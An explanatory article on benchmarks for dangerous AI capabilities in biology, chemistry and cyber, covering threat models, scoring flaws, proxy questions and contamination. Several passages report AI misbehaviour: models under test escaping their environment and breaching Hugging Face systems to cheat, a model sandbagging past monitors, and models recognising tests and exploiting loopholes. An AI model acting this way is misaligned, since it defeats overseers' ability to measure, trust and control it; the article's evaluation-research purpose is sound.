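# Benchmarks for dangerous AI capabilities: designing them, reading their scores and sharing their results

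## What these benchmarks are and what is inferred from their scores

A dangerous-capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, meant to show whether an AI model has skills that could help someone cause severe harm. Most concern biology, chemistry or cyberattacks. One might contain a few hundred exam questions about laboratory work, and another a few dozen programs with security flaws for the model to exploit. Developers and governments use the scores, together with other evidence, to decide how heavily to guard a model and whether to release it.

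A benchmark score measures how well a model performs a set of tasks, not how dangerous it is. A model that answers 80% of a set of virology questions correctly has shown that it can answer virology questions. Claims about whether it would help a person make a weapon, and how much harm would follow, need separate support. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews hundreds of papers, and its main theme is this gap between measurement and risk.

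### Who runs the tests, and when

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic run many of the tests on their own models before release and publish results in a system card, the report that accompanies the model. Government institutes also test models. The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that leading models had exceeded expert baselines (human specialists' scores on the same questions) on a variety of biology and chemistry tests, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS. Independent evaluators include SecureBio for biology and the security company Irregular for cyberattacks.

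Outside evaluators have little time to test a model before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates for one OpenAI model. SecureBio received access on 26 October 2026, sent preliminary findings four days later, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. SecureBio had under three weeks in all, and one week with the versions closest to what the public would use.

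Some measurement happens earlier, during training, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Frontier Capability Assessments* that a benchmark may reveal little about a model before fine-tuning, the later training that adapts it to particular uses. Governments may also see results before the public does. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company previewed the model's capabilities to the US government before the June launch and, at the government's request, began with a small group of trusted partners.

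Published scores sometimes change. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI corrected a SecureBio result for GPT-6 Astra, a model it had released in September, from 61.6% to 59.2%. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reported that web search had been switched on in the original run but not in the comparison models' runs.

### Knowledge questions, agentic tasks and refusal tests

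In a knowledge benchmark, the model answers difficult questions, and testers compare its accuracy with that of specialists. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory virology, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% against an expert baseline of 21.6%.

An agentic benchmark gives the model tools and a goal that takes many steps to reach. In ExploitGym, one of the cyber benchmarks in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model receives a program with a known flaw and must turn the flaw into a working attack. It earns credit only if it retrieves a hidden code from the target and an automated judge confirms that it used the intended flaw. ExploitBench, in the same card, gives partial credit for intermediate progress, so a score of 50% means something different on each benchmark. In ReproBAIT, a biology benchmark from SecureBio, an agent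 must rebuild a published biological AI tool from the scientific papers alone. Scores there can exceed 100% because they are measured relative to the published tool's performance.

Refusal benchmarks record what the model declines to do. BioTIER, which SecureBio also ran, mixes hazardous and benign biology queries and checks that the model refuses the hazardous ones and answers the rest.

A refusal test measures safeguards, meaning the model's trained refusals and the separate filters that block requests or answers. It does not measure what the model could do if it complied. Companies that make DNA to order screen the orders for dangerous sequences, and one benchmark in SecureBio's report tests whether an agent can evade that screening. The report gives results for three variants of the same underlying model, GPT-6.2 Astra. An early variant, with the filters off, refused 2.1% of the requests.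 After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them, again with the filters off. A variant without any biological safeguards refused none and scored 69.8% on the task. A model can therefore refuse every request and still have considerable skill at the task. SecureBio notes that users can sometimes get past filters with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat safeguards) or receive trusted access with the filters off.

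Refusals can distort a capability score too. GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model that OpenAI offers only to approved organisations, has the same weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) as GPT-6 Astra but refuses less. On one test of biological-risk knowledge, Infobae reported, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions and scored 78.3%, while GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% and scored 63.3%. The scoring gave no credit for refusals, so two products with the same underlying ability scored 15 points apart. OpenAI also calculates a version that counts every refusal as a correct answer, which puts GPT-Rosalind-6 at 85.0%. SecureBio reports a refusal-corrected score, which is the accuracy on only the questions the model answered. This comes closer to measuring ability, although the questions a model refuses may be harder or easier than the ones it answers.

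### From the proposals of 2023 to the system cards of 2026

In 2023 Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and co-authors proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and use the results to guide training and release. Later that year Anthropic and OpenAI published the first frameworks built on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger protections, and governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. The summit led to the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), counts twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. By September 2026 OpenAI had already retired two of the benchmarks it used to identify "High" cyber capability because of saturation, meaning that models scored so high that the tests could no longer distinguish between them. OpenAI's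 *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published that November, has separate groups of biology tests for the company's High level and its top level, Critical, along with tests of cyberattack and AI self-improvement. Some of the newest tests have no pass mark. For example, Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of a simulated laboratory task, weeks long in real time, for which the company has not yet determined what result would be concerning.

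### Five links from a score to harm

Anyone who moves from a benchmark score to a decision about a model accepts five inferences on the way:

1. from the score to the ability the test is meant to measure;
2. from ability in the test to ability that someone can obtain in use;
3. from that ability to real help for a person;
4. from help to a completed attack;
5. from attacks to expected harm, and so to a decision.

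An invented example shows how each can fail. Suppose a model gets 90% of the answers right on a benchmark of 200 questions like this one. A student moves baker's yeast from an old flask into fresh broth, and a day later the old flask is cloudy but the new one is still clear. The model must choose which of four things she should check first, and the right answer is whether the broth was still hot when the yeast went in. Yeast is harmless, but finding out why a culture failed takes similar skill with a dangerous organism, so the question serves as a proxy task, a safe stand-in for the dangerous one.

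The 90% may not reflect troubleshooting skill at all. If the three wrong options are implausible, the model can choose by elimination, and if the questions were online before training, it may have memorised them. These possibilities cast doubt on the test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability its makers say it measures. OpenAI suspects a similar problem behind GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was working on, then recalled a different, already published flaw and used that to break in. Scoring errors can also make a result too low. On another cyber benchmark, SEC-bench Pro, OpenAI found that the public grading program could not trace attacks to their causes accurately enough, which limited how high scores could go.

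Even if the skill is real, the testers may in effect have seen a different model from the one the student uses. They try to get the model's best performance through prompting, tools, extra training and repeated attempts, which is called elicitation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* states that the company runs capability tests at maximum reasoning effort and content-safety tests at the lowest setting it deploys. A student on a basic plan might get a worse answer about her yeast than the testers got, and the product ought to refuse if she asked about a dangerous organism. But a patient user with a jailbreak and better tools might get more out of the model than the testers did.

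A model that answers an exam question correctly also may not help a student at the bench. The question describes both flasks clearly and offers four options. At the bench, the student may not think to compare the flasks, may misunderstand the advice, or may find the same advice in a textbook. The important measure is uplift, the gain in what a person achieves with the model over what the same kind of person achieves without it. Trials with people measure uplift directly, and the two that CSIS cites had different results. In one, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol compared with people who had only the internet. The other, a 153-person laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, found no significant effect on completing the multi-stage work.

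Even if the model can rescue the yeast culture, that would be only one of many steps in a weapons project, and the others might need materials, equipment or hands-on skill that no chatbot supplies. A threat model describes who might cause a harm, what steps they would take, and what stops them now. A step at which most attempts fail without help is a bottleneck. CSIS considers an impressive skill a dangerous capability only when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. Help with troubleshooting yeast might do that for some attackers, but not for one who already employs a microbiologist.

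The gap between a test score and real harm is much smaller for cyberattacks, because the model can carry out the steps itself. In July 2026, with no human attacker involved, OpenAI models under test escaped their isolated environment and compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, obtaining information that helped them cheat on the test. Even so, a high score does not mean a model can break into every target. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware but none of the seven hardest, and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts, working with other targets, did see the model break into a hardened browser and an operating-system kernel. Irregular's 15 hardest challenges again went unsolved when GPT-6.2 Astra was tested, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad*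 (2026).

The last inference also depends on how many people would try, how much damage each success would do, how well defenders would respond, and how much risk is acceptable. The yeast questions provide none of this information, and developers often decide before they have it. For example, OpenAI treated the 2025 launch of ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology and chemistry, while stating in the *ChatGPT agent* system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

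A benchmark gives direct evidence about the model, but evidence about people, materials and defences must come from other sources. Developers have ways to shorten the chain of inference from score to risk. The Frontier Model Forum describes relative assessments, in which a developer argues that a new model is safe enough because it scores consistently below one already on the market without trouble. The developer doesn't have to estimate harm again, but any mistake in the earlier judgement carries over. A bottleneck assessment looks for a necessary skill that the model lacks. If experts have named the right bottleneck, failure on a good test of it is reassuring whatever the model's other scores. A threat simulation has people attempt a safe version of the core steps with and without the model. This replaces several assumptions with an experiment, but costs much more.

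### The evaluation gap

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, describes a general "evaluation gap" in which performance on tests before release does not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the world. One reason is that tests leave out much of the complexity of real work, so they often seem to overstate practical usefulness. Models' abilities are also uneven. A system that answers expert-level science questions may miscount the objects in a picture or fail to recover from a basic error in a long task.

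Tests can also understate risk. According to the report, it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in the test, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. The two kinds of error can't be assumed to cancel out. A benchmark could overstate what a novice would manage with a model and also miss what the model would do outside the test, and readers can't tell from the score which error is larger. On biological weapons, Bengio and colleagues add that it remains difficult to assess how much material barriers still hold people back, so the step from getting a model's help to completing an attack is poorly measured.

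The report draws on evidence published before December 2025. Later results have increased concern about undetected capability. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when pushed to evade the company's monitors, could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, which is known as sandbagging. GPT-6.2 Astra then showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi notes that the newer model did slightly worse on the tests for High biological capability. He worries about sandbagging there, though he says this comes more from a general concern than from the scores. Because OpenAI's experiments pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, they don't show whether it has sandbagged in an ordinary test.

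## Choosing what to measure, starting from a way harm could happen

Testers can measure only a few of a model's many skills, so they start from a threat model and choose skills that could get someone past one of the obstacles in it. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI's safety framework requires the company to identify a causal path from a type of capability to severe harm before tracking it. OpenAI says it needs more research and threat modelling before it can measure some other capabilities.

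### From a harm to a test

CSIS lists six things that an evaluation should specify:

1. the harm, and the point at which it becomes feasible;
2. the actor, and what that actor already has;
3. the bottleneck that the model removes or weakens;
4. how far the model makes the attempt faster, larger, more reliable, easier to hide or less dependent on expertise;
5. the physical obstacles and human work that remain;
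6. whether the same ability also helps defenders.

In an invented example, a team works through the list for the release of a dangerous pathogen. The team takes its actor from a sample threat model in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. The actor is a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. The choice of actor matters because the same model can help one group a great deal and another hardly at all. CSIS pictures the harm as a gate at the top of a ladder. The gate's height represents how hard the harm is to bring about, not how bad it would be. A state laboratory starts with most of the rungs in place, while novices start with few.

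The next task is to list the steps that lead to the harm. OpenAI divides the creation of a biological threat into ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Four general steps are enough here: planning, materials, laboratory work and release.

Now the team looks for the bottleneck. Suppose experts think that, without a model, the group has a 50% chance of getting through planning, 20% for materials, 5% for laboratory work and 50% for release, given that the earlier steps succeeded. Multiplying the four gives a 1 in 400 chance of completing the attack. A model that made planning certain to succeed would raise this only to 1 in 200, but one that lifted the laboratory step to 50% would raise it to 1 in 40. Laboratory work is therefore the bottleneck. Materials are a serious obstacle too, but a chatbot can't supply a controlled sample. It could still help someone get round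 the suppliers' checks, which SecureBio tests separately. Experts seldom have numbers like these, so they identify the bottleneck from past cases and their own judgement.

The team then needs a safe task that requires the same skill. Questions about failed yeast cultures, like the one in the previous section, would work.

Finally, the team decides what result would change its mind. Suppose specialists average 40% on the yeast questions. The team could agree beforehand that a score below 20% changes nothing, that a score from 20% to 40% means running a harder test, and that anything higher means treating the laboratory barrier as weakened and running a trial with novices. Without such a rule, a developer who gets a high score can decide afterwards that the test was too easy to matter. OpenAI had not yet set such a rule for its weeks-long simulated laboratory task. The Frontier Model Forum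 considers expert performance a natural line for ruling out risk, but points out that this assumes help well below expert level would not be enough to make an attack feasible.

The last two items on the CSIS list limit what the team can conclude. Even if a model answers every yeast question correctly, the obstacles to obtaining materials and releasing a pathogen remain. The troubleshooting skill is also useful to hospitals and vaccine laboratories.

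### When a comparison is enough, and when it isn't

A developer can sometimes skip the search for a bottleneck and rely on a relative assessment, which compares the new model with an older one. The developer can argue that the new model scores lower or, according to the Frontier Model Forum, that it is about as capable as a model that specific safeguards made safe, provided the new model has the same safeguards. Relative assessments suit models that are less capable than the leading ones. They work less well when a model outscores every reference model or gains an ability that the old benchmarks didn't cover, such as interpreting what is happening at a laboratory bench. The developer then has to ask which obstacles the new ability might remove. Some developers set a trigger in advance, such as a certain rise in scores or length of time, after which they run a fuller assessment.

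Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial of whether its new model, Beam, gave novices more help than an existing model, Kimi K3, in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The trial involved no laboratory work and only 20 participants, one of whom was a significant outlier, and the result was not statistically significant. Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. A null result between two models can't support that on its own, because both might help equally. To support it, Reflection would have needed a group working without either model, or plans so poor that they were plainly useless.

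A bottleneck assessment can also go wrong if experts name the wrong bottleneck. If most groups get stuck on planning rather than laboratory work, a model could fail every yeast question and still remove their main obstacle. The Frontier Model Forum similarly notes that a model that fails at devising new biological threats may still help an attacker in ways nobody tested. It adds that an attacker could combine two models, each of which lacks a skill that the other has.

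### Building a benchmark from a threat model

*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public attempt to turn a threat model into questions. It covers bacterial weapons and begins with three criticisms of earlier biological benchmarks. First, their questions range over the whole subject without any link to an attacker's tasks. A model might get only 25% of them right, but those answers could together explain one complete task, and the average score would hide this. Second, the benchmarks don't distinguish between attackers. A state programme would ask about the latest techniques and a small extremist cell would ask basic questions, but the cell is more likely to attempt an attack and has more to gain from a model's help. Third, the benchmarks leave out the parts of an attack that aren't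 biology, such as choosing a target and avoiding the police.

Ackerman and colleagues therefore started with the attack as a whole and divided it up. They worked with ten biosecurity experts to define nine categories of activity and 27 narrower elements. The experts then listed 117 tasks, noting whether each was essential or merely helpful and how much they thought AI could contribute. Seven experts and eight people with little or no technical background in biology wrote 2,991 questions an attacker might ask while attempting these tasks. The researchers included non-experts because a novice attacker would ask different questions from a microbiologist. They then removed questions that anyone could easily answer without AI, merged duplicates and set aside questions about terrorism in general, which left 1,361. They published the categories and elements but share the task list only with vetted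 users, because the tasks, listed in order, could serve as a blueprint for an attack.

Testers then have to turn the questions into prompts, the exact words they give a model. The second paper, *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025), describes how the team collected more than 7,000 candidate prompts by generating them online, having people play the attacker, and searching existing benchmarks. The team removed duplicates, weak prompts, and prompts that ordinary web searches easily answered, since those could not reveal uplift. The final set, the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark (B3), has 1,010 prompts.

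Unlike many benchmark builders, the team uses the names of real weapons-relevant bacteria. The published literature on these bacteria differs from that on harmless species, so a model's skill with one group may not carry over to the other. The sample text in *STREAM (ChemBio)* reflects the more common view that a troubleshooting test without known weapons pathogens is still informative.

*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot. The team ran B3 on one openly available model, which refused only 8.1% of the prompts. The team does not name the model because the developers of a safe model would expect it to refuse most of them. The refusal rate was low partly because the team tried to get past refusals. After discarding nonsensical answers, including some that confused the bacterium *Brucella*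 with Brussels sprouts, the team had 942 left. Fifteen experts rated them for accuracy, completeness, novelty, danger to the public, and how readily a user would accept them.

The answers were usually accurate but less often complete. At the lower of two risk thresholds, 6 out of 10, 87.7% of answers passed for accuracy, 42.3% for completeness and 17.8% for danger. Only 10.0% passed on all three, and only 1.0% did at the higher threshold, 8 out of 10. Ackerman and colleagues judged the model's biological risk relatively low and graded it B+ overall at the lower threshold and A− at the higher one.

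The 10.0% figure depends heavily on how the team combines the ratings. It rises to 47.6% if an answer counts when it is either dangerous or both accurate and complete. (The paper's breakdown by category puts this looser measure at around 90%, which can't be right, because the pass rates for completeness and danger mean that no more than about 60% of answers could qualify.) The team's own complaint about averages also partly applies to the pilot. Ten per cent is about 94 answers, and it matters whether they are scattered across tasks or together explain one essential task. The paper breaks the share down by category, where it runs from 0% to 16%, but a category can contain more than 20 tasks. The experts also only read the answers. Nobody tried to use them, so the claim that they would give an attacker uplift is based on the earlier searches.

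### Risks nobody listed, and degrees of failure

A threat model covers only the dangers its creators have thought of. Ackerman and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, no one who builds these benchmarks has planned a biological attack, and a real attacker may have stronger reasons to look for an unexpected route.

Safety benchmarks generally have this limit. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 170, or 81%, cover only known risks that their designers defined in advance. Another 33 look for new forms of familiar risks, such as new ways to trick a model into complying. Five treat well-known machine-learning problems as safety risks, and only two look for behaviour that nobody had anticipated. The sample includes tests for bias and offensive language, so the percentages do not describe dangerous-capability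 benchmarks specifically. Some of the narrowness is unavoidable, because designers must identify a bottleneck before they can write a test for it. They can still record which routes to harm they left out, but only 72 of the 210 benchmarks document such blind spots.

Yu and colleagues also found that 166 of the benchmarks, or 79%, rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail scoring. Such a test may give the same failing score to a model that reveals a textbook fact and a model that supplies a workable plan. Of the benchmarks, 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for how they set the levels. B3's ratings separate slightly dangerous answers from very dangerous ones, but it is hard to say how much more dangerous a B+ answer is than an A answer.

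### Why FUSE does not produce a single score

*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a testing framework from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, assumes an attacker with general scientific literacy and ordinary paid access to a model, but no specialist training or laboratory. This attacker needs a model that contains dangerous knowledge, has to get it to help, and must then get an answer good enough to act on. FUSE measures these three requirements as knowledge, defence and harm, and gives each model a profile of separate scores.

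For knowledge, the model answers 3,773 multiple-choice questions. Jin and colleagues convert the results into an ability estimate with item response theory, a method from educational testing that takes account of how hard each question is. The chance of a correct answer is

P = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and 0.25 is the chance of guessing right among four options. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 62.5% chance. The unit of ability is the logit, and the scale has no top mark. On the chemistry questions GPT-5.5 scored +1.21 logits, with 79.5% of its answers correct, and the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo scored −4.09, with 44.0% correct.

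For defence, an automated attacker presses the model over five rounds of conversation, and an AI judge rates from 0 to 100 how well the model's safeguards hold. "Harm" here means how usable the model's text would be to an attacker, not injury to anyone. To measure it, Jin and colleagues give the model 200 open-ended queries and report how often it gives no usable reply, and the average severity, from 0 to 100, of the replies in which it complies.

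Adding a logit, a judge's rating and a percentage would produce a meaningless number. Even multiplying the two parts of the harm score, which the researchers do as a side calculation, can hide important differences between models. Suppose one model refuses 95% of dangerous queries, but its answers average 80 for severity. A second model refuses only 20%, and its answers average 5. The expected severity per query is 4 for both (0.05 × 80 and 0.80 × 5). Someone with a good jailbreak would still much prefer the first model, and its developer would need stronger safeguards, because the second model offers little dangerous help even when it answers.

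Claude Opus 4, one of 12 commercial models tested on chemistry and biology, scored 97.0 for defence in biology and 82.0 in chemistry, although it scored higher for knowledge in chemistry. Across the 12 models, defence ranged from 60.2 to 99.6, but the average severity of their answers differed by at most 8.6 points. A model that is harder to persuade therefore does not necessarily give milder answers once persuaded.

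The scores are better for ranking models than for judging how dangerous any of them is. Three human experts ranked the models in a broadly similar order to the AI judge, but the judge's ratings were higher by 23.8 points for defence and 18.4 for harm. The defence score also counts an empty reply as a refusal, and for one model up to 78.6% of turns were empty, so the score can reflect a filter in front of the model as much as the model itself. The threat model excludes physical work and agents that work on their own for long periods.

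### Whether the threat models are sound

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) question two threat models behind much of this work. The first is that chatbots help people find information and plan an attack, and the second is that specialised biological AI tools help them design something harmful. They found few studies on chatbots. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, scored attack plans from 45 participants, and OpenAI ran a study with 100. Neither study found a statistically significant advantage for people who had a model as well as the internet.

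Peppin and colleagues' deeper objection is that a better plan is an early step, and they knew of no empirical study connecting it to the later ones. This objection would hold even if the studies had found an advantage. They want researchers to analyse the whole chain, from an attacker's intention to the production and release of a living organism, including access to materials and laboratories. In the invented example above, perfect help with planning only doubled a very small chance of success. Peppin and colleagues see similar limits with the design tools, which still require scarce data and skilled users.

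Early benchmark results fit this criticism. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) points out that GPT-4 correctly answered 60–75% of the questions on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction, while studies of several models found no significant uplift over using the internet alone. The WMDP score would therefore have been a misleading measure of uplift.

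The evidence that Peppin and colleagues reviewed is now old, and they did not claim that it would hold for later models. The Effective Altruism Forum post *how to solve ai biosecurity* notes that OpenAI had reversed its earlier assessment by April 2025. The two newer trials described earlier support Peppin and colleagues' argument about the chain better than their reassurance about chatbots, since novices got help writing a protocol but no significant help completing laboratory work.

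The reply to Peppin and colleagues is that a test of a precursor skill, one that an attacker would need early on or in a general form, can be informative before anyone has modelled the whole chain. FUSE offers some support. Only 304 of its 3,773 knowledge questions concern specific hazards, and the rest are background science. When Jin and colleagues ranked the models on those 304 alone, the order was close to that for the full set (a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match). Questions about ordinary science can therefore indicate which models know more about dangerous subjects, though not whether that knowledge would help a novice. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biology benchmark for AI agents, suggests a more direct response to the objection, which is to use tasks that match successive steps on a path to harm, each with a human baseline, so that testers can estimate a model's chances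 of completing the whole path.

Precursor tests provide the strongest evidence when a model fails them. Testers can use such a test as a rule-out test, treating failure as evidence that the model lacks a dangerous capability. A model that can't work out why a yeast culture died, even after testers have tried hard to get its best performance, is unlikely to guide a novice through harder laboratory work.

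## Writing questions that are safe to hold and cannot be answered by guessing

The yeast questions are safe to publish, but they give only indirect evidence of how a model would do with a dangerous organism. Questions about a close relative of that organism would give better evidence, and questions about the organism itself would be better still, but each change would make a leak more harmful. Anyone who obtained the questions about the dangerous organism itself would also get an answer key, already checked by specialists, showing which of several plausible methods works.

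Designers handle this dilemma in different ways. Ackerman and colleagues named real bacteria and restricted access to part of their work. Others choose safer subjects and publish everything. Either way, designers must also keep guesswork and memorised answers from raising the score.

### Safe substitutes in WMDP

Anyone can read the questions in WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), the multiple-choice test mentioned in the previous section. Li, Pan and colleagues introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), when most tests of hazardous knowledge were private. It has 4,157 four-option questions: 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. Academics and consultants drew up threat models for the three fields, then wrote questions about what an attacker would need to know. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the whole set cost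 more than $200,000.

The team avoided the most dangerous knowledge by asking about something close to it. In biology, they asked about published research on making existing pathogens more transmissible, because it covers much of the knowledge needed to develop a new virus. In chemistry, questions on a single topic can range from harmless to very dangerous, so the team wrote questions near the boundary between the two. For cyberweapons, they asked about separate components, such as what triggers the weapon and how it spreads.

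Experts flagged some of the resulting questions as still too sensitive, and the team dropped them all. Two more specialists then examined each biology and chemistry question, and the team took legal advice on whether publication would comply with US export controls.

Li and colleagues kept 122 of the rejected biology questions private and used them to check whether WMDP is a good proxy. If it is, a model should do about as well on the private questions as on the published ones, and anything that lowers one score should lower the other. They tested two openly available models before and after unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge. Unlearning cut Zephyr-7B's score on the published biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Each model scored about the same on the private questions as on the published ones, both before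 and after unlearning.

This is only weak support for using proxies, because the check covered just two models and the private questions came from the same project as the published ones. Any clue in the wording that helped a model answer one set would probably have helped it answer the other.

As with other precursor tests, a low score on WMDP is more informative than a high one. Li and colleagues point out that a model that does well may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. WMDP could therefore still work as a rule-out test even if shortcuts raised scores somewhat, but with a large increase, few models would score low enough for anyone to rule out a dangerous capability.

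### Answers that give themselves away

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) measured how much shortcuts matter in WMDP by showing three models only the answer options for the biology questions. Random guessing would score 25%, but the models scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%. All three chose correctly on 405 (31.8%) of the 1,273 questions in the version the team used. Three models guessing independently at random would all be right on about 20.

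One clue is length, and always choosing the longest option gives a score of 46%. Question writers often add qualifications to the right answer to make it strictly true, but take less care with the wrong ones. In the yeast question, the right option might be "whether the broth was still hot enough to kill the yeast when she added it", next to "the size of the flask" and "the brand of sugar". A reader who had never seen a yeast culture could pick the right option by its length alone.

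Memorised answers can't fully explain the result, because the highest score came from Llama 3.3, whose training data reportedly ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP's release. Knowledge of biology may explain part of it. For example, one of the 405 questions asks what a particular enzyme does in influenza viruses, and a model that knows the subject could pick out the one true statement without seeing the question. The 31.8% is therefore the share of questions that models can answer from the options alone, sometimes by using knowledge of biology.

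O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions, which left a "robust" set of 868. An ordinary model they had trained scored 73.3% on the removed questions and 43.2% on the rest. Its score on the full set, 52.8%, would have overstated its knowledge.

They also tried a format in which the model never sees the options together, so it can't compare them. They calculated how likely the model was to write each option as the answer, corrected for length, and counted the most likely option as the model's choice. This format doesn't work for every question, and they had to drop 197, including those with options such as "all of the above".

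The same models scored differently in the two formats. The team had trained some models on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The most strictly filtered model still scored 39.9% on the ordinary version of WMDP's biology questions, but the filtered models did no better than chance when they could not compare the options. Much of their apparent remaining knowledge was probably an effect of the question format.

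In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained models on deliberately false texts about biological threats. They expected this to lower the models' scores, but the scores often rose. They suspect that the texts made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit clues in the answer options.

These results complicate research on unlearning, which still often uses WMDP accuracy as a measure, as *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) does. A filtered model that had seen little of the relevant material still scored about 40%. Zephyr-7B scored 29.3% after unlearning, which is lower than one might expect from ignorance alone. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but unlearning may have damaged the model's ability to handle the whole subject as well as removing facts. Li and colleagues found that their other unlearned model produced gibberish when they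 tried to force it to answer.

### Selecting every correct statement

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Jasper Götting of SecureBio and co-authors published in 2025, is harder to answer by guessing. It asks models to troubleshoot complex virology protocols. Troubleshooting depends partly on tacit knowledge, which people learn in the lab and seldom write down, so the answers are less likely to be in a model's training data. VCT also uses images. In the yeast example, a photograph of the two flasks could replace the sentence saying that one is cloudy and the other clear, and the model would have to detect the difference from the image.

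Unlike WMDP, VCT also presents a list of statements from which the model must select every correct one and none of the others. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used VCT and similar tests to compare novices with and without AI models. The lists in that study had 4 to 10 statements. A yeast question of this kind might give five possible reasons why the new flask stayed clear and ask which ones fit the evidence. A model that judged four of the five correctly would get no credit.

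Someone who guesses whether each of k statements is true or false has a 1 in 2^k chance of getting them all right, because only one of the 2^k possible combinations is correct. The format also gives less reward for partial knowledge, as the last column shows.

| Format | Blind guess | Guess when sure about two of the options or statements |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one of 4 options | 1 in 4 (25%) | 1 in 2, if both are wrong |
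| Select all correct statements from 4 | 1 in 16 (6.3%) | 1 in 4 |
| Select all correct statements from 5 | 1 in 32 (3.1%) | 1 in 8 |
| Select all correct statements from 10 | 1 in 1,024 (0.1%) | 1 in 256 |

VCT's question format explains why its expert baseline can be as low as 21.6%. That would be worse than guessing on an ordinary four-option test, but it is several times the score expected from guessing on VCT. The experts faced the same format as the models. Searching the web doesn't help novices much either. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with internet access but no AI had up to 90 minutes for each VCT question and averaged 5.1%.

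The drawback is that a model gets no credit for a question if it misjudges a single statement. If a model judges each statement correctly 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it would get full marks on 59% of questions with five statements (0.9⁵) but only 35% of those with ten (0.9¹⁰). A reader who saw the 35% might badly underestimate how useful the model would be to someone in a laboratory. Zhang and colleagues therefore also counted how many statements a person would have to add to or remove from the model's answer to correct it, which separates near misses from wild guesses.

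The format also does not remove shortcuts. If true statements tend to be longer or more cautious than false ones, a model can still use the pattern. A model that used such a clue to judge each statement correctly 70% of the time would score about 17% on questions with five statements, more than five times the rate for blind guessing. SecureBio has since updated the test and describes the new version, VCT-v2, as more resistant to shortcuts.

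An early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on VCT and about the same on VCT-v2. If it had relied heavily on shortcuts that the update removed, its score should have fallen, unless the new version was easier in some other way. This is some evidence that the original score reflected skill, though both versions could share clues that nobody has noticed.

### Questions that leak

Even a well-written question stops measuring skill once a model has learned the answer in training. This is called contamination. It can happen by accident, because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the web, and someone may have published the questions there, perhaps with the answers, in a forum post or a paper.

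People taking a test can find leaked questions too. Zhang and colleagues collected data on eight benchmarks in 2025. Two were public: Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which covers expert knowledge in many fields, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical skills in biology research. A few participants found questions from both posted in full online. The team stopped collecting HLE data early and gathered more on other benchmarks. They continued with LAB-Bench because participants could find very few of its questions, and they asked participants not to look at the answers. They trusted them to comply because most worked on site for hourly pay and earned nothing extra for a high score.

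The leak makes one of the study's results harder to interpret. On most of the benchmarks, the best model alone outscored novices helped by models, but on HLE the novices scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues think that working back and forth with a model helps more on open-ended questions. That may be right, but the team was also worried enough about leaked HLE questions to stop early.

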